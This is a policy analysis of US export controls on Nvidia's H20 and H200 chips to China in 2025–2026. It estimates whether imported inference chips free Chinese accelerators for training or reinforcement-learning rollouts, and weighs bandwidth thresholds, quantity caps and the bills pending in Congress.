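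The second change, US approval of H200 sales, had brought few chips to China by 14 July 2026, when Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the number shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The shortages at Zhipu and Moonshot that year therefore came when almost no H200s were arriving legally.

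Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August, and by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia sold US$2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, Reuters reports.

Dividing this sum by an estimated H200 price gives an estimate of the number of chips sold. IFP calculates that the H200 offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, and 70 percent as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar. Epoch AI puts the B300's price at roughly $40,000. An H200 would then cost about $24,000 based on bandwidth, or about $25,000 based on arithmetic. At those prices, Nvidia's sales amount to about 100,000 H200s, or fewer if the sum includes other equipment.

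Not all of these chips were in use on the mainland. If five companies each received 10,000, the mainland gained 50,000 H200s, fewer chips than Huawei makes in two weeks. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $14 billion, so most cannot be part of that quarter's sales. Nvidia may still own many of them. Tom's Hardware reported in August that the company was holding around 500,000.

The fourth change was Nvidia's halt, which it announced on 17 November. If sales would otherwise have continued at the same rate, China now gets about 100,000 fewer H200s a quarter.

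| Period | Change in legal imports | Approximate number of chips | Other changes at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | H20 sales stopped | 250,000 not delivered | Companies used stockpiles and improved their software |
| January to mid-July 2026 | H200 sales allowed, few shipped | Very few | Demand from coding agents surged |
| August to October 2026 | First significant H200 deliveries | 100,000 sold, perhaps half of them in use on the mainland | Huawei's output was growing |
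| From November 2026 | Nvidia stopped shipping | Up to 100,000 a quarter not delivered | The US restricted overseas computing |

None of these changes isolates the effect of imports on training, because demand, software and domestic supply changed too, and a new model could fill a company's servers within days. The November stop coincided almost exactly with the new US restrictions on overseas computing, so a later delay to a Chinese model could be due to either. Smuggling makes the effect even harder to isolate, because chips kept arriving when legal sales stopped.

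The H200 deliveries are a particularly poor test of whether imported inference chips free other chips for training, because Chinese officials wanted companies to train on the H200s. A company that did so would have trained more after the deliveries without moving any other chips from inference to training.

Prices give clearer evidence that H200s were scarce. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. That is more than $110,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the server, and over four times the estimated price of the chip alone. The price does not show whether buyers wanted the chips for training or for serving users.

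A convincing test would need records of how many chips each company used for training and for inference before and after a delivery. Researchers could then compare companies that received chips in August with those still waiting. The comparison could still mislead if Beijing gave the first chips to companies that were about to start a large training run.

A much larger test may come from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards from Nvidia, according to AsiaOne. The cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with US rules. The order is for twice as many chips as Huawei is expected to produce in 2026, though each card may do less work than a Huawei chip. Beijing could still stop the order, as it did with an earlier card, the RTX 6000D.

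### Exports and domestic production

A released chip does not have to stay in China. Leicht expects each H20 to free one Huawei chip for export, but at the measured serving speeds an H20 does less than half the work of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Even fewer chips are freed if some of the H20s' output goes to new users.

Exports would also probably involve new chips, not used ones. If a Chinese company bought H20s and ordered fewer Ascends as a result, Huawei could sell the difference abroad. But if the company ordered as many Ascends as before and moved its older ones to training, Huawei would have no extra chips to export. The same imported H20s therefore cannot fully free Ascends for both export and training. While Chinese companies are turning customers away, they are likely to buy whatever Huawei can make, unless Beijing decides that winning foreign customers is worth a longer shortage at home.

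The calculation so far also assumes that imports do not reduce Huawei's production. IFP argues that China cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so American chips add to the supply. It also expects Beijing to guarantee a market for domestic chips through purchasing rules. Epoch AI's account of the memory shortage supports the assumption for 2026, because if another customer were waiting, a lost order would not leave Huawei with unsold chips.

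The assumption is less likely to hold over several years. Huawei's suppliers might invest less if they expected steady imports from Nvidia. Leicht also thinks that continued use of Nvidia's inference chips would delay the close integration of Chinese hardware and software. Companies that serve users on Nvidia chips have less reason to improve their software for Ascends, which could leave the released Ascends harder to train on.

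Any loss of domestic production caused by the imports reduces the gain. If 100 H20s do the serving work of 35 Ascend 910Cs but lead Huawei to make ten fewer 910Cs, the net addition is worth 25 910Cs, and the number released for training falls by more than a quarter. If Huawei makes 35 fewer, the imports release none.

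## Can inference chips do part of the training themselves?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it generates, and generating them is inference. An H20 can therefore do part of the training, even if it never frees another chip from serving users. The Institute for Progress made this argument against H20 sales in 2025, and several Chinese companies have since described training systems that work this way.

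### One round of reinforcement learning

Suppose a model is learning to program. It first writes 16 solutions to each of several hundred problems. A test program then runs every solution and scores it 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Finally, the training software updates the model's parameters to make it more likely to write solutions like the successful ones. Engineers call the attempted solutions "rollouts".

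*Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the most widely used method, which compares attempts at the same problem. If 4 of the 16 solutions work, the average score is 0.25, so a working solution is 0.75 above average and a failed one is 0.25 below. These differences are rescaled and then determine how strongly, and in which direction, each attempt changes the parameters. The chips that write the attempts then receive the new parameters, and the next round begins.

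Only the update needs a backward pass and a tightly connected cluster. Small groups of chips can write attempts independently, as in serving.

Writing answers usually takes most of the training time. Qin and colleagues, who include engineers at Moonshot, measured three training jobs in which it took 63, 84 and 87 percent. In the last job, which trained Kimi K2, updating the model's more than a trillion parameters took only 10 percent. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64 percent for writing in a much smaller model, and *SortedRL* (2026) reports that the share can be 70 percent when answers can run to 16,000 tokens. The share is lower when the model has to work with other software. It was 54 percent for a programming task in *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), partly because preparing the test environments took another 15 percent.

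Writing takes these large shares of the time even though updating needs about three times as much arithmetic per token. If writing takes 70 percent of the time and updating 30 percent, the chips do arithmetic only about a seventh as fast while writing as while updating, which is why an H20 can be useful for the writing.

### How the two groups of chips communicate

When one set of chips writes the attempts and another updates the model, the attempts travel one way and the new parameters travel back. The attempts are small, and the parameters need to cross only once per round. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *StreamRL* that sending a 72-billion-parameter model over an 80-gigabit line between data centres took less than ten seconds, or under 2 percent of the round. By contrast, a pre-training run split between two sites has to exchange gradients after every pass.

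Slower connections do lengthen training. In *AReaL-Hex*, the two groups of chips shared a connection of about 12 gigabits per second, and updating the parameters on the chips that generate text took nearly 14 percent of the training time. Software can avoid much of this delay. Gao and colleagues sent the parameters while the chips were still generating text, which cut the wait for a 32-billion-parameter model from 157 seconds to about 10.

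The chips that generate attempts can therefore be in a different city from the training cluster. H200s that Beijing keeps out of the mainland could generate attempts in Hong Kong for a cluster in Shenzhen, if Hong Kong has the electricity to run them.

### Experiments with H20s and H800s

Four research groups have tested systems in which H20s generate text and H800s update the model. Three of the systems are described in *StreamRL*, *AReaL-Hex* and *RollArt*. *Weave* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth, which lets several training jobs share the same two groups of chips.

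| Source | Set-up | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 32 H20s write in one data centre and H800s update in another; 7-billion-parameter model | H800s do both in one data centre | 1.23 to 1.31 times the throughput per unit of hardware cost |
| *AReaL-Hex* | H20s write and H800s update; models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | H800s do both, at the same total cost | 1.31 to 1.50 times the throughput |
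| Gao and colleagues | 24 H20s and 64 H800s write, and 32 H800s update; models of 8 to 32 billion parameters | 72 H800s write and 32 update, at about the same cost | Rounds 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast |
| Wu, Cao and colleagues | 328 H20s write and 328 H800s update, shared by many jobs | The same chips write and update for each job | The same work at 1.38 times lower cost |

Gao and colleagues also report a larger gain. Rounds ran 1.31 to 2.05 times as fast on 96 H800s and 32 H20s as on 128 H800s. Part of that gain came from better scheduling, so the comparison in the table is better evidence about the chips.

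All four groups include researchers at StepFun, Ant Group or Alibaba, all Chinese companies. Wu, Cao and colleagues, several of whom work at Alibaba, say it is becoming standard in this kind of training to write attempts on separate GPUs from those that update the model. Their production clusters ran 5,000 reinforcement learning jobs in April 2025 and more than 14,000 in September. These experiments used fairly small models, but Gao and colleagues also trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 3,000 GPUs for Alibaba's coding product, Qoder. In that run, five GPUs wrote attempts for every one that updated the model.

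The gains in the table are relative to cost, and an H20 costs about 35 percent as much as an H800. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy more H800s will care more about how much of an H800's work each H20 can do. *AReaL-Hex* describes a mixed cluster of 32 GPUs that matched the speed of 24 H800s. The hourly prices in the paper imply that the cluster contained 8 H800s and 24 H20s. The 24 H20s therefore did the work of 16 H800s, or two thirds of an H800 each. This probably overstates the H20's relative performance, because the paper assumes a lower memory bandwidth for the H800 than other sources give.

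The result also depends on the task. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about as much. On mathematics problems, where the model writes long answers, the H20s took 49 to 79 percent as long as the H800s. On a game with many turns, where the model has to keep reading new information, the H800s took as little as 53 percent as long as the H20s. Per chip, an H20 did 0.42 to 0.68 times the work of an H800 on mathematics, but as little as 0.18 times on the game. The 0.18 figure is close to the ratio of the chips' arithmetic speeds, 0.15, because reading is limited by arithmetic speed.

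Training AI agents often involves many turns, so the H20 may be less useful for agents than for mathematics. When Gao and colleagues used only H20s for writing across mixed agent tasks, training was slower than with H800s of about the same total cost. The best arrangement sent tasks with more writing to H20s and those with more reading to H800s.

### How many training chips H20s can save

Suppose a laboratory uses 1,000 H800s for reinforcement learning, with writing taking 70 percent of their chip-hours and updating taking the rest. If H20s take over all the writing, the laboratory frees the equivalent of 700 H800s for pre-training or more reinforcement learning.

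| Kind of writing | Work of one H20, in H800s | H20s needed to save 700 H800s |
|---|---|---|
| Long mathematics answers | 0.42 to 0.68 | 1,030 to 1,660 |
| Large batches, as when serving DeepSeek-R1 | 0.36 | 1,940 |
| Many-turn game, worst case | 0.18 | 3,960 |

With fewer H20s, the gain is proportionally smaller. On mathematics, 500 H20s would add the equivalent of 210 to 340 H800s, enough for 21 to 34 percent more reinforcement learning. The laboratory could do at most 3.3 times as much reinforcement learning, with all 1,000 H800s updating. That would require writing 3.3 times as many attempts, which would take 3,430 to 5,530 H20s. Any additional H20s would have no attempts left to write.

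Using H20s to write attempts avoids two losses that occur when they serve customers. None of the H20s' output goes to new customers, and the H800s they replace are already in a training cluster. An H20 that writes attempts saves 0.18 to 0.68 of an H800, while one that serves customers frees only about 0.03 to 0.14 of an H800 for training. The serving estimate uses the measured serving speed, a release fraction of 0.1 to 0.4 and a usable share of 0.8 to 1. A laboratory that has H800s writing attempts therefore gains more training capacity by giving that work to its H20s than by using them to serve customers.

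A company with paying customers waiting may still prefer to use its H20s for serving. It may also be able to do both, because user demand varies over the day and the chips can generate attempts when they would otherwise be idle. Wu and Liu (2026), in *RLBoost*, built a system that generates attempts on GPUs that other users may reclaim at any time, and moves unfinished attempts to other chips if their GPU is reclaimed. The system improved cost efficiency by 28 to 49 percent compared with using only reserved GPUs.

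### Synthetic data and evaluation

Models also generate training data for other models, and this work is even easier to move to separate chips. The data does not have to come from the latest version of the model being trained, so the chips can generate it weeks before the training run and anywhere in the world. Somala describes a cycle in which a reasoning model generates synthetic data, developers fine-tune a base model on it, and the improved model generates better data.

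Inference chips could contribute to pre-training without running any of it, by generating large amounts of synthetic text. Ant Group's H20s each generated 675 tokens per second when running DeepSeek-R1. At that speed, 10,000 H20s would generate 3.5 trillion tokens in six days, a tenth of what Meituan used to pre-train LongCat-2.0. Developers would discard some of this text, and more synthetic data does not always produce a better model.

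Evaluation also requires inference, and developers often use a second model to judge the answers. In reinforcement learning, the judge's parameters stay fixed, so the chips running it do not need updated parameters after every round. Gao and colleagues set aside four H800s for a judge model and found that the chips were busy only 7.4 percent of the time on average. Moving the judging to a shared service made better use of the chips. H20s could run such a service, but if judging needs so little computing power, this would free few H800s. Somala expects more from automated research, in which AI agents propose and analyse experiments. That would require a lot of inference, though the experiments would still need training chips.

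### Domestic chips can write attempts too

Chinese companies do not need imported chips for this work. In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026), Li, Nie and colleagues, including engineers at StepFun, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on H800s while chips from Huawei and Iluvatar CoreX wrote the attempts. Of the combinations they tested, using only these domestic chips for writing produced the most tokens per dollar. Adding H800s made the writing faster but more expensive.

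An imported H20 therefore adds to the existing supply of suitable chips, and it matters most when domestic chips are scarce. The result also strengthens the claim that imports free up useful domestic chips. Ascends in small groups at different sites are almost useless for pre-training, but they can generate the attempts used in training once imported chips take over serving their users.

H20s may still be easier than Ascends to use alongside H800s. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the chips generating text and the chips updating the model must calculate matching probabilities for each token, or the updates may go wrong. H20s and H800s are Nvidia chips of the same generation and can run the same software, so their results should match more closely than those of an H800 and an Ascend.

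### Did Tencent train Hunyuan-Large on H20s?

The Institute for Progress argues that Tencent may have used H20s to train a whole model, Hunyuan-Large. It cites Tencent's public code repository, which mentions H20s in connection with training the model, and an independent analysis of the training procedure. But it acknowledges that the repository's instructions cover only fine-tuning.

The institute also estimates that the full training required 3.5×10^24 operations, which would have taken about 2,700 H20s four to nine months. That is the most H20s a company can put in one cluster before US rules may class it as a supercomputer. DeepSeek trained a model of about the same size in less than two months, so the institute considers it likely that Tencent had a larger cluster of H20s.

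This last step is weak because DeepSeek trained on H800s, and its schedule is little evidence of Tencent's. Tencent could have taken longer, or pre-trained the model on other chips, since it also had a stock of more powerful ones. The repository is good evidence that H20s can fine-tune a large model, and makes it plausible that Tencent used them this way, but it does not establish that Tencent pre-trained Hunyuan-Large on them.

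Pre-training on H20s would have been possible with enough of them. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H20s could perform 3.5×10^24 operations in about 68 days. But fewer than a sixth as many H800s could do the same work in the same time at the same utilisation.

### What limits the gain

Pre-training gains little from separate inference chips. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* explains that pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning spend most of their computing power on forward and backward passes over existing data, leaving no attempts for inference chips to write. The overall benefit therefore depends on how much reinforcement learning a laboratory does. If reinforcement learning uses half of all training chip-hours and writing attempts uses 70 percent of that half, H20s could handle 35 percent of the total. If reinforcement learning uses only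 a tenth, they could handle 7 percent.

Updating a model's weights still needs strong chips. According to *AReaL-Hex*, processing a token in training costs about 3.1 times as much on an H20 as on an H800, although the H20 costs only a third as much to rent. This implies that one H800 trains about nine times as fast as one H20, even though the paper lists its arithmetic as only five times as fast. H20s alone can train small models, and *StaleFlow* (2026) describes post-training a 7-billion-parameter model on 64 of them. For larger models, a company with no H800s or similar chips would probably do better to run the updates on Ascends, as the Shenzhen group did when it post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

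The model also changes during training, so if the H20s keep writing while the H800s update it, some attempts come from an older version and may be less useful for improving the new one. In the *StaleFlow* experiments, accepting older attempts reduced waiting but slowed learning. Gao and colleagues found that accepting attempts two versions old, instead of one, slowed progress late in training. A one-version delay may do little harm, since Zhong and colleagues found that it hardly affected the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model.

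According to Qin and colleagues, many developers still insist on using attempts from the current version of the model because this makes training more stable. Each group of chips then sits idle while the other works, the H20s writing attempts and the H800s updating the model, which can cancel out the savings. Wu, Cao and colleagues found that simply separating the two groups cost $940 an hour, compared with $710 when the same chips did both tasks. Their system reduced this to about $510 by running one training job's updates while another job's attempts were being written. To do this, a company needs several suitable training jobs at once.

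Adding more H20s does not always make a round faster. In one round analysed in *EfficientRollout*, 99 percent of the answers finished within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. Another H20 could not speed up that answer much, because the model writes one token at a time. However, the H20 is well suited to finishing these last answers, when few requests are still running.

### Inference chips and training chips

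Calling the H20 an inference chip describes the work it does best, which can be part of training. Compared with an H800, its value depends on the task:

| Task | Work of one H20, in H800s |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and updates | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Writing attempts, with much reading | as little as 0.18 |
| Serving users in large batches | 0.36 |
| Writing long mathematics answers | 0.42 to 0.68 |

The distinction between training chips and inference chips still holds for pre-training, but it matters much less in reinforcement learning, where inference can take up most of the chip-hours. A limit on arithmetic speed therefore restricts some stages of training much more than others. The H20 is also more useful to a laboratory that already has good training chips, because H20s can generate the model's attempts at problems and leave those chips free to update its weights. Alibaba and other companies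 with large stocks of H800s would benefit more than a new developer with only H20s.

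## Should export rules treat inference chips as a separate class?

US export rules have no category for inference chips. They limit arithmetic speed, so Nvidia made the H20 comply by reducing that speed while keeping the chip's memory fast.

The rules score each chip by total processing performance (TPP), which is teraflops multiplied by bits per number. Since October 2023, a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China. A lower-scoring chip can also need one if it has a high performance density, which is the score divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. The density limit is 1.6 for chips scoring at least 2,400 and 3.2 for chips scoring at least 1,600.

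The H20 performs 296 teraflops with 8-bit numbers, according to IFP, so it scores 2,368, about 1 percent below the 2,400 line. At that score, a processor's density stays under 3.2 if it is larger than 740 square millimetres, as Nvidia's Hopper processors are. The rules set no limit on memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 more bandwidth than the H800.

The Institute for Progress points out an inconsistency in US export rules, which restrict high-bandwidth memory sold separately but not memory packaged with a processor. A Chinese company that could not import the memory alone could still import an H20 containing it.

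The arithmetic limits partly achieved their purpose, since pre-training a model on H20s takes seven to nine times as many chips as on H800s, but they barely affected serving. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by sending Nvidia a letter, without changing the thresholds. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* notes that the government had published no follow-up rule when it reversed its decision in July.

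### The case for limiting the total

If imported chips can take over inference work and free Chinese accelerators for training, limiting each chip's arithmetic performance gives only partial protection. The number of chips sold also matters, and may matter more than what each chip does best.

On 7 December 2025, the day before President Trump approved H200 sales, IFP argued for limiting China's total computing power. It estimated how much computing power the United States and China would each gain from chips made in 2026. The table shows the US figure divided by the Chinese one. The 4-bit column assumes that American companies make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips support but Hopper and Huawei chips do not.

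| Scenario | US lead, 8-bit arithmetic | US lead, 4-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 exports | 1.3 to 4.0 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

The export scenarios differ in the size of Chinese demand and in whether Nvidia's suppliers can expand. If suppliers can't expand, each H200 made for China uses memory and factory capacity that could have gone into a Blackwell for an American customer. IFP assumes that the Chinese government adds up to $15 billion in subsidies, that smugglers bring in some Blackwells, and that imports don't replace any Chinese production.

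These are estimates for unlimited sales, which never happened. For the lead to fall from 21-fold to 4-fold with US supply unchanged, China's total would have to grow more than fivefold. If Huawei made all of China's chips in 2026, adding the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would reduce a 21-fold lead to about 13-fold. The 100,000 or so that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October would reduce it to about 19-fold.

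IFP values the lead in computing power because more of it lets a country train larger models, support more AI companies and serve more users. IFP adds that if AI systems come to do much of AI research, total inference capacity could decide which country leads. These reasons apply whether or not imported inference chips free Chinese accelerators for training.

However, the total depends on the unit. One H200 equals 6.7 H20s by TPP but only 1.2 by memory bandwidth. One H200 used directly for training does the work of about one H800. At the release fractions that seem plausible for leading developers, 6.7 H20s serving users would release between 0.2 and 1 H800 for training. If the same H20s generated attempts for reinforcement learning instead, they could save 1.2 to 4.5 H800s. A limit in TPP would therefore be reasonably strict on H20s that serve users and much too loose on H20s that help with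 reinforcement learning.

### The case against

Leicht objects that a limit on total computing power would change the purpose of US policy. The controls that began in 2022 targeted China's ability to build frontier models. American officials, including then secretary of state Antony Blinken, said they were not trying to hold back the Chinese economy. China's AI+ strategy is to use AI in every industry, which requires a lot of inference but few training chips. A ban on inference chips would directly undermine that strategy, and Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether the US would next restrict access to American models or electrical equipment.

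Leicht thinks calling the policy a limit on total computing power would not reassure them. The US government itself describes AI as a central driver of growth, so limiting computing power for AI looks like limiting growth.

Leicht then argues that China already promotes AI as hard as it can, so it would have to respond in some other way. The possibilities he lists include a state-run project to build advanced AI, sabotage of American laboratories, tighter controls on rare materials and an earlier move against Taiwan. He does not predict which is most likely. He argues that a country that is ahead has the most to lose from disruption, and he thinks the United States is ahead. He remains unsure whether the United States should sell H20s.

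Beijing has retaliated before. According to Rhodium Group, China restricted licences for rare earths and magnets in 2025 after the US Commerce Department declared that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate American rules. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later suggested that the US government had allowed H20 sales again in return for access to magnets. But a tariff war was under way at the time, so the episode is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a chip ban alone. When Congress took up new chip restrictions in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

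Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is harder to reconcile with Leicht's account. A government that thought its growth depended on imported inference chips would probably not have told companies to avoid the H20. Leicht suggests that changes in US policy provoked that warning and that a firm American commitment to exports might have reversed it. But the United States then approved the much better H200, and Beijing kept most of those chips off the mainland.

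Brookings opposes tight limits on economic grounds, arguing that the harder it is for Chinese companies to buy American chips, the more China will invest in its own. Huawei already sells phones and other devices widely outside the United States, which would help it sell data-centre chips to the same countries. Brookings would let Nvidia sell China highly capable chips but not its best ones.

The Trump administration also argues that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Lutnick said the aim of selling H20s was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", meaning Nvidia's chips and the software that runs on them. When the H200 rule appeared in January 2026, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department said sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

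Rhodium Group calls this a "sliding scale", because the United States would sell better chips as Huawei's improve. It sees a flaw in the incentives, since Beijing has an extra reason to support Huawei if every better Ascend obliges Washington to offer a better Nvidia chip. The administration also ran into a related problem, because its AI adviser, David Sacks, had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200 by the time the rule for it appeared (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

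The scarcity argument is stronger over several years than over one. A shortage of American chips gives Huawei more customers and more reason to invest, but the main limit on its output in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, and extra orders cannot quickly increase the supply of that memory.

Brookings and IFP also make incompatible assumptions about Huawei's sales. An H200 can slow Huawei down only if its buyer orders fewer Ascends as a result, in which case China's total computing power grows by less than one H200. If the buyer orders just as many Ascends, the total grows by a full H200 and Huawei loses no sales. IFP's assumption that Ascend sales won't fall fits 2026 better, because Huawei has more buyers than chips.

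### What the release fraction changes

Suppose Chinese companies import 100,000 H20s and serve users with them, and each H20 does 0.4 times the work of an Ascend 910C. Suppose also that companies can use 60 percent of the released Ascends for some kind of training and 30 percent for large pre-training runs. The table shows the result in 910Cs at a low and a high release fraction.

| Release fraction | Added serving for new demand | Released chips usable for any training | Released chips usable for large pre-training |
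|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32,000 | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| 0.8 | 8,000 | 19,200 | 9,600 |

China Telecom pre-trained its 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 of these Ascend chips. The imports would free enough Ascends for a cluster of that size at a release fraction of 0.8, but fewer than a third of the chips needed at 0.2.

The difference between these two rows could decide the matter for an official who wants to slow only the training of frontier models. At a release fraction of 0.2, most of the benefit goes to users of chatbots and coding tools. The official would still have to consider reinforcement learning, where H20s help with training whatever the release fraction is.

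In both rows, the imports add serving capacity equivalent to 40,000 Ascends, and IFP objects to all of it.

Leicht's case weakens as the release fraction rises. If the fraction were 0.8, banning H20s would mainly restrict training, as US policy had aimed to do since 2022. If it were 0.2, the ban would mainly restrict serving, and Beijing would be largely right to see it as an economic measure. The plausible range for leading developers is 0.1 to 0.4, which supports Leicht's reading.

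A high release fraction also weakens the administration's argument about dependence. A company that serves users on H20s and trains on the released Ascends has to write training software for Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's failed attempt in 2025 showed how difficult that is, but a company that succeeds no longer needs Nvidia for training, the hardest part of its work. Selling H20s could then speed up the shift to Huawei that Lutnick wanted to prevent. This would not happen if the released chips were H800s, because the company would still train on Nvidia hardware.

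For the H200, the release fraction makes little difference to anyone's argument, because the buyer can simply train on the chip.

### A bandwidth threshold

The Institute for Progress proposed two ways to cover inference chips. The government could add memory bandwidth to its thresholds, or it could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with memory that already needs a licence when exported on its own. Bills in Congress have taken the first approach. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* describes a 2025 bill, the GAIN AI Act, with a threshold of 1.4 terabytes per second. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) uses the same figure. The H20 has almost three times that bandwidth.

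If officials then refused the licences, the chips would not help training in either way, since they would neither serve users nor generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Nvidia would have little left to sell for inference in data centres. A chip below the threshold would have slower memory than Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which reaches 1.6 terabytes per second without high-bandwidth memory.

Early in 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had about 1.3 million H20s on order, worth more than $16 billion. The Institute for Progress argues that Nvidia could have used the same factory capacity to make chips for other customers. That argument does not apply to chips Nvidia has already built, and Brookings reports that the company took a charge of more than $5 billion when H20 sales stopped. A bandwidth threshold is also the most likely to provoke the reaction that Leicht fears, because it singles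 out chips for running models.

### A cap on quantity

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the H200 rule of January 2026 already caps the total TPP of a product shipped to China at half the total shipped to American customers since the product went on sale. The rule applies only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, which is 35 percent above the H200's bandwidth.

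A cap limits substitution but doesn't stop it, and officials can set one without knowing the release fraction. Its value depends on how high it is set. Lawfare criticises the 50 percent cap for still allowing a large quantity, and IAPS calculated that the permitted H200s would raise China's processing power for 2026 by more than 250 percent. That would cut the 21-fold lead IFP estimates to about six-fold. The cap applies to each product separately, so a second type of chip would get its own allowance.

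The same formula would allow almost no H20s, because Nvidia designed that chip for China and has few American customers for it. A better cap would set one limit for all products, based on both arithmetic performance and bandwidth. Nvidia would lose any sales above that limit, and the Treasury would lose the 25 percent tariff on them.

### Conditions on use

A licence could allow serving on imported chips and forbid training on them, but this would not restrict any Chinese accelerators that the imports free for training. It could even encourage substitution, since a buyer barred from training on its imports has to use them for serving and train on other chips.

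The US rule on supercomputers has the same weakness. It limits a single cluster to about 2,700 H20s. The Institute for Progress calculates that the 1.3 million on order would therefore have had to go to some 500 separate sites. Pre-training works poorly when chips are spread out like this, but companies can serve users from groups of 16 chips. A buyer could obey the rule at every site, use the H20s for inference, and still move its Ascends to training.

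The January rule does not forbid training. It bars military users and requires buyers to screen anyone who rents the chips. A cloud company needs US permission to give an undisclosed customer the parameters of a model trained on its chips. By default, Commerce still refuses requests to transfer these chips within China, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). All these conditions apply only to the imported chips. To prevent substitution, a licence would also have to control how the buyer uses its Huawei chips, which American inspectors could not check and Beijing would be very unlikely to accept.

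Tracking the imports would not solve this, because a chip's location does not show whether it is training or serving models. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes a version of the bill that requires a way to verify whether chips have gone to forbidden destinations. Rehman objects that the bill allows periodic inspections, which a buyer could prepare for, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

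### Renting instead of selling

Leicht likes the idea of American companies renting out H20s while keeping control of them. Nvidia would still make money, and the owners could reduce or cut off the service. He doubts this would satisfy Beijing, which would not want its economy to rely on data centres that a foreign government could shut down.

Renting chips to a company permits the same substitution as selling them, because the company can serve users in Shanghai from rented chips in Malaysia and train on the Ascends that used to serve them. But renting is reversible. If the owner ended the contract, the company would have to return its Ascends to serving or turn users away.

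In November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted large chip rentals to Chinese companies. The reported limit is about 760 H200s, which equals about 5,070 H20s by total processing performance (TPP). Those H20s could do the serving work of roughly 1,800 to 2,200 Ascend 910Cs. Because TPP counts only arithmetic, the limit again leaves more room for inference chips.

### Congress in December 2026

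Congress is close to writing new limits into law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act covers the machines that make them.

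Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, sees up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of these measures will pass. Darrell West of Brookings expects Trump would have to sign a defence bill containing them because Trump wants the military spending.

Scott made his decision shortly before a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In his opening statement, Scott spoke of smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Caps on licensed sales don't cover smuggled chips. Many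 of these chips are good for training, and imported H20s could free them for it by taking over inference work.

Negotiators had not published the final text by 4 December. The Senate's April version of the AI OVERWATCH Act and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), from June, are both close to IFP's position. Both would require officials to certify, before approving a sale, that it would not harm the US lead in total installed processing power. They would also cancel existing licences and block new ones until Commerce sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

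Yet both still treat inference chips more leniently. High memory bandwidth alone would subject a chip to licensing, but only arithmetic speed and density would lead to a ban. A new chip that matched the H20's arithmetic speed and density would not be banned, however fast its memory was. Under the June version, Congress could stop such a sale only by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto.
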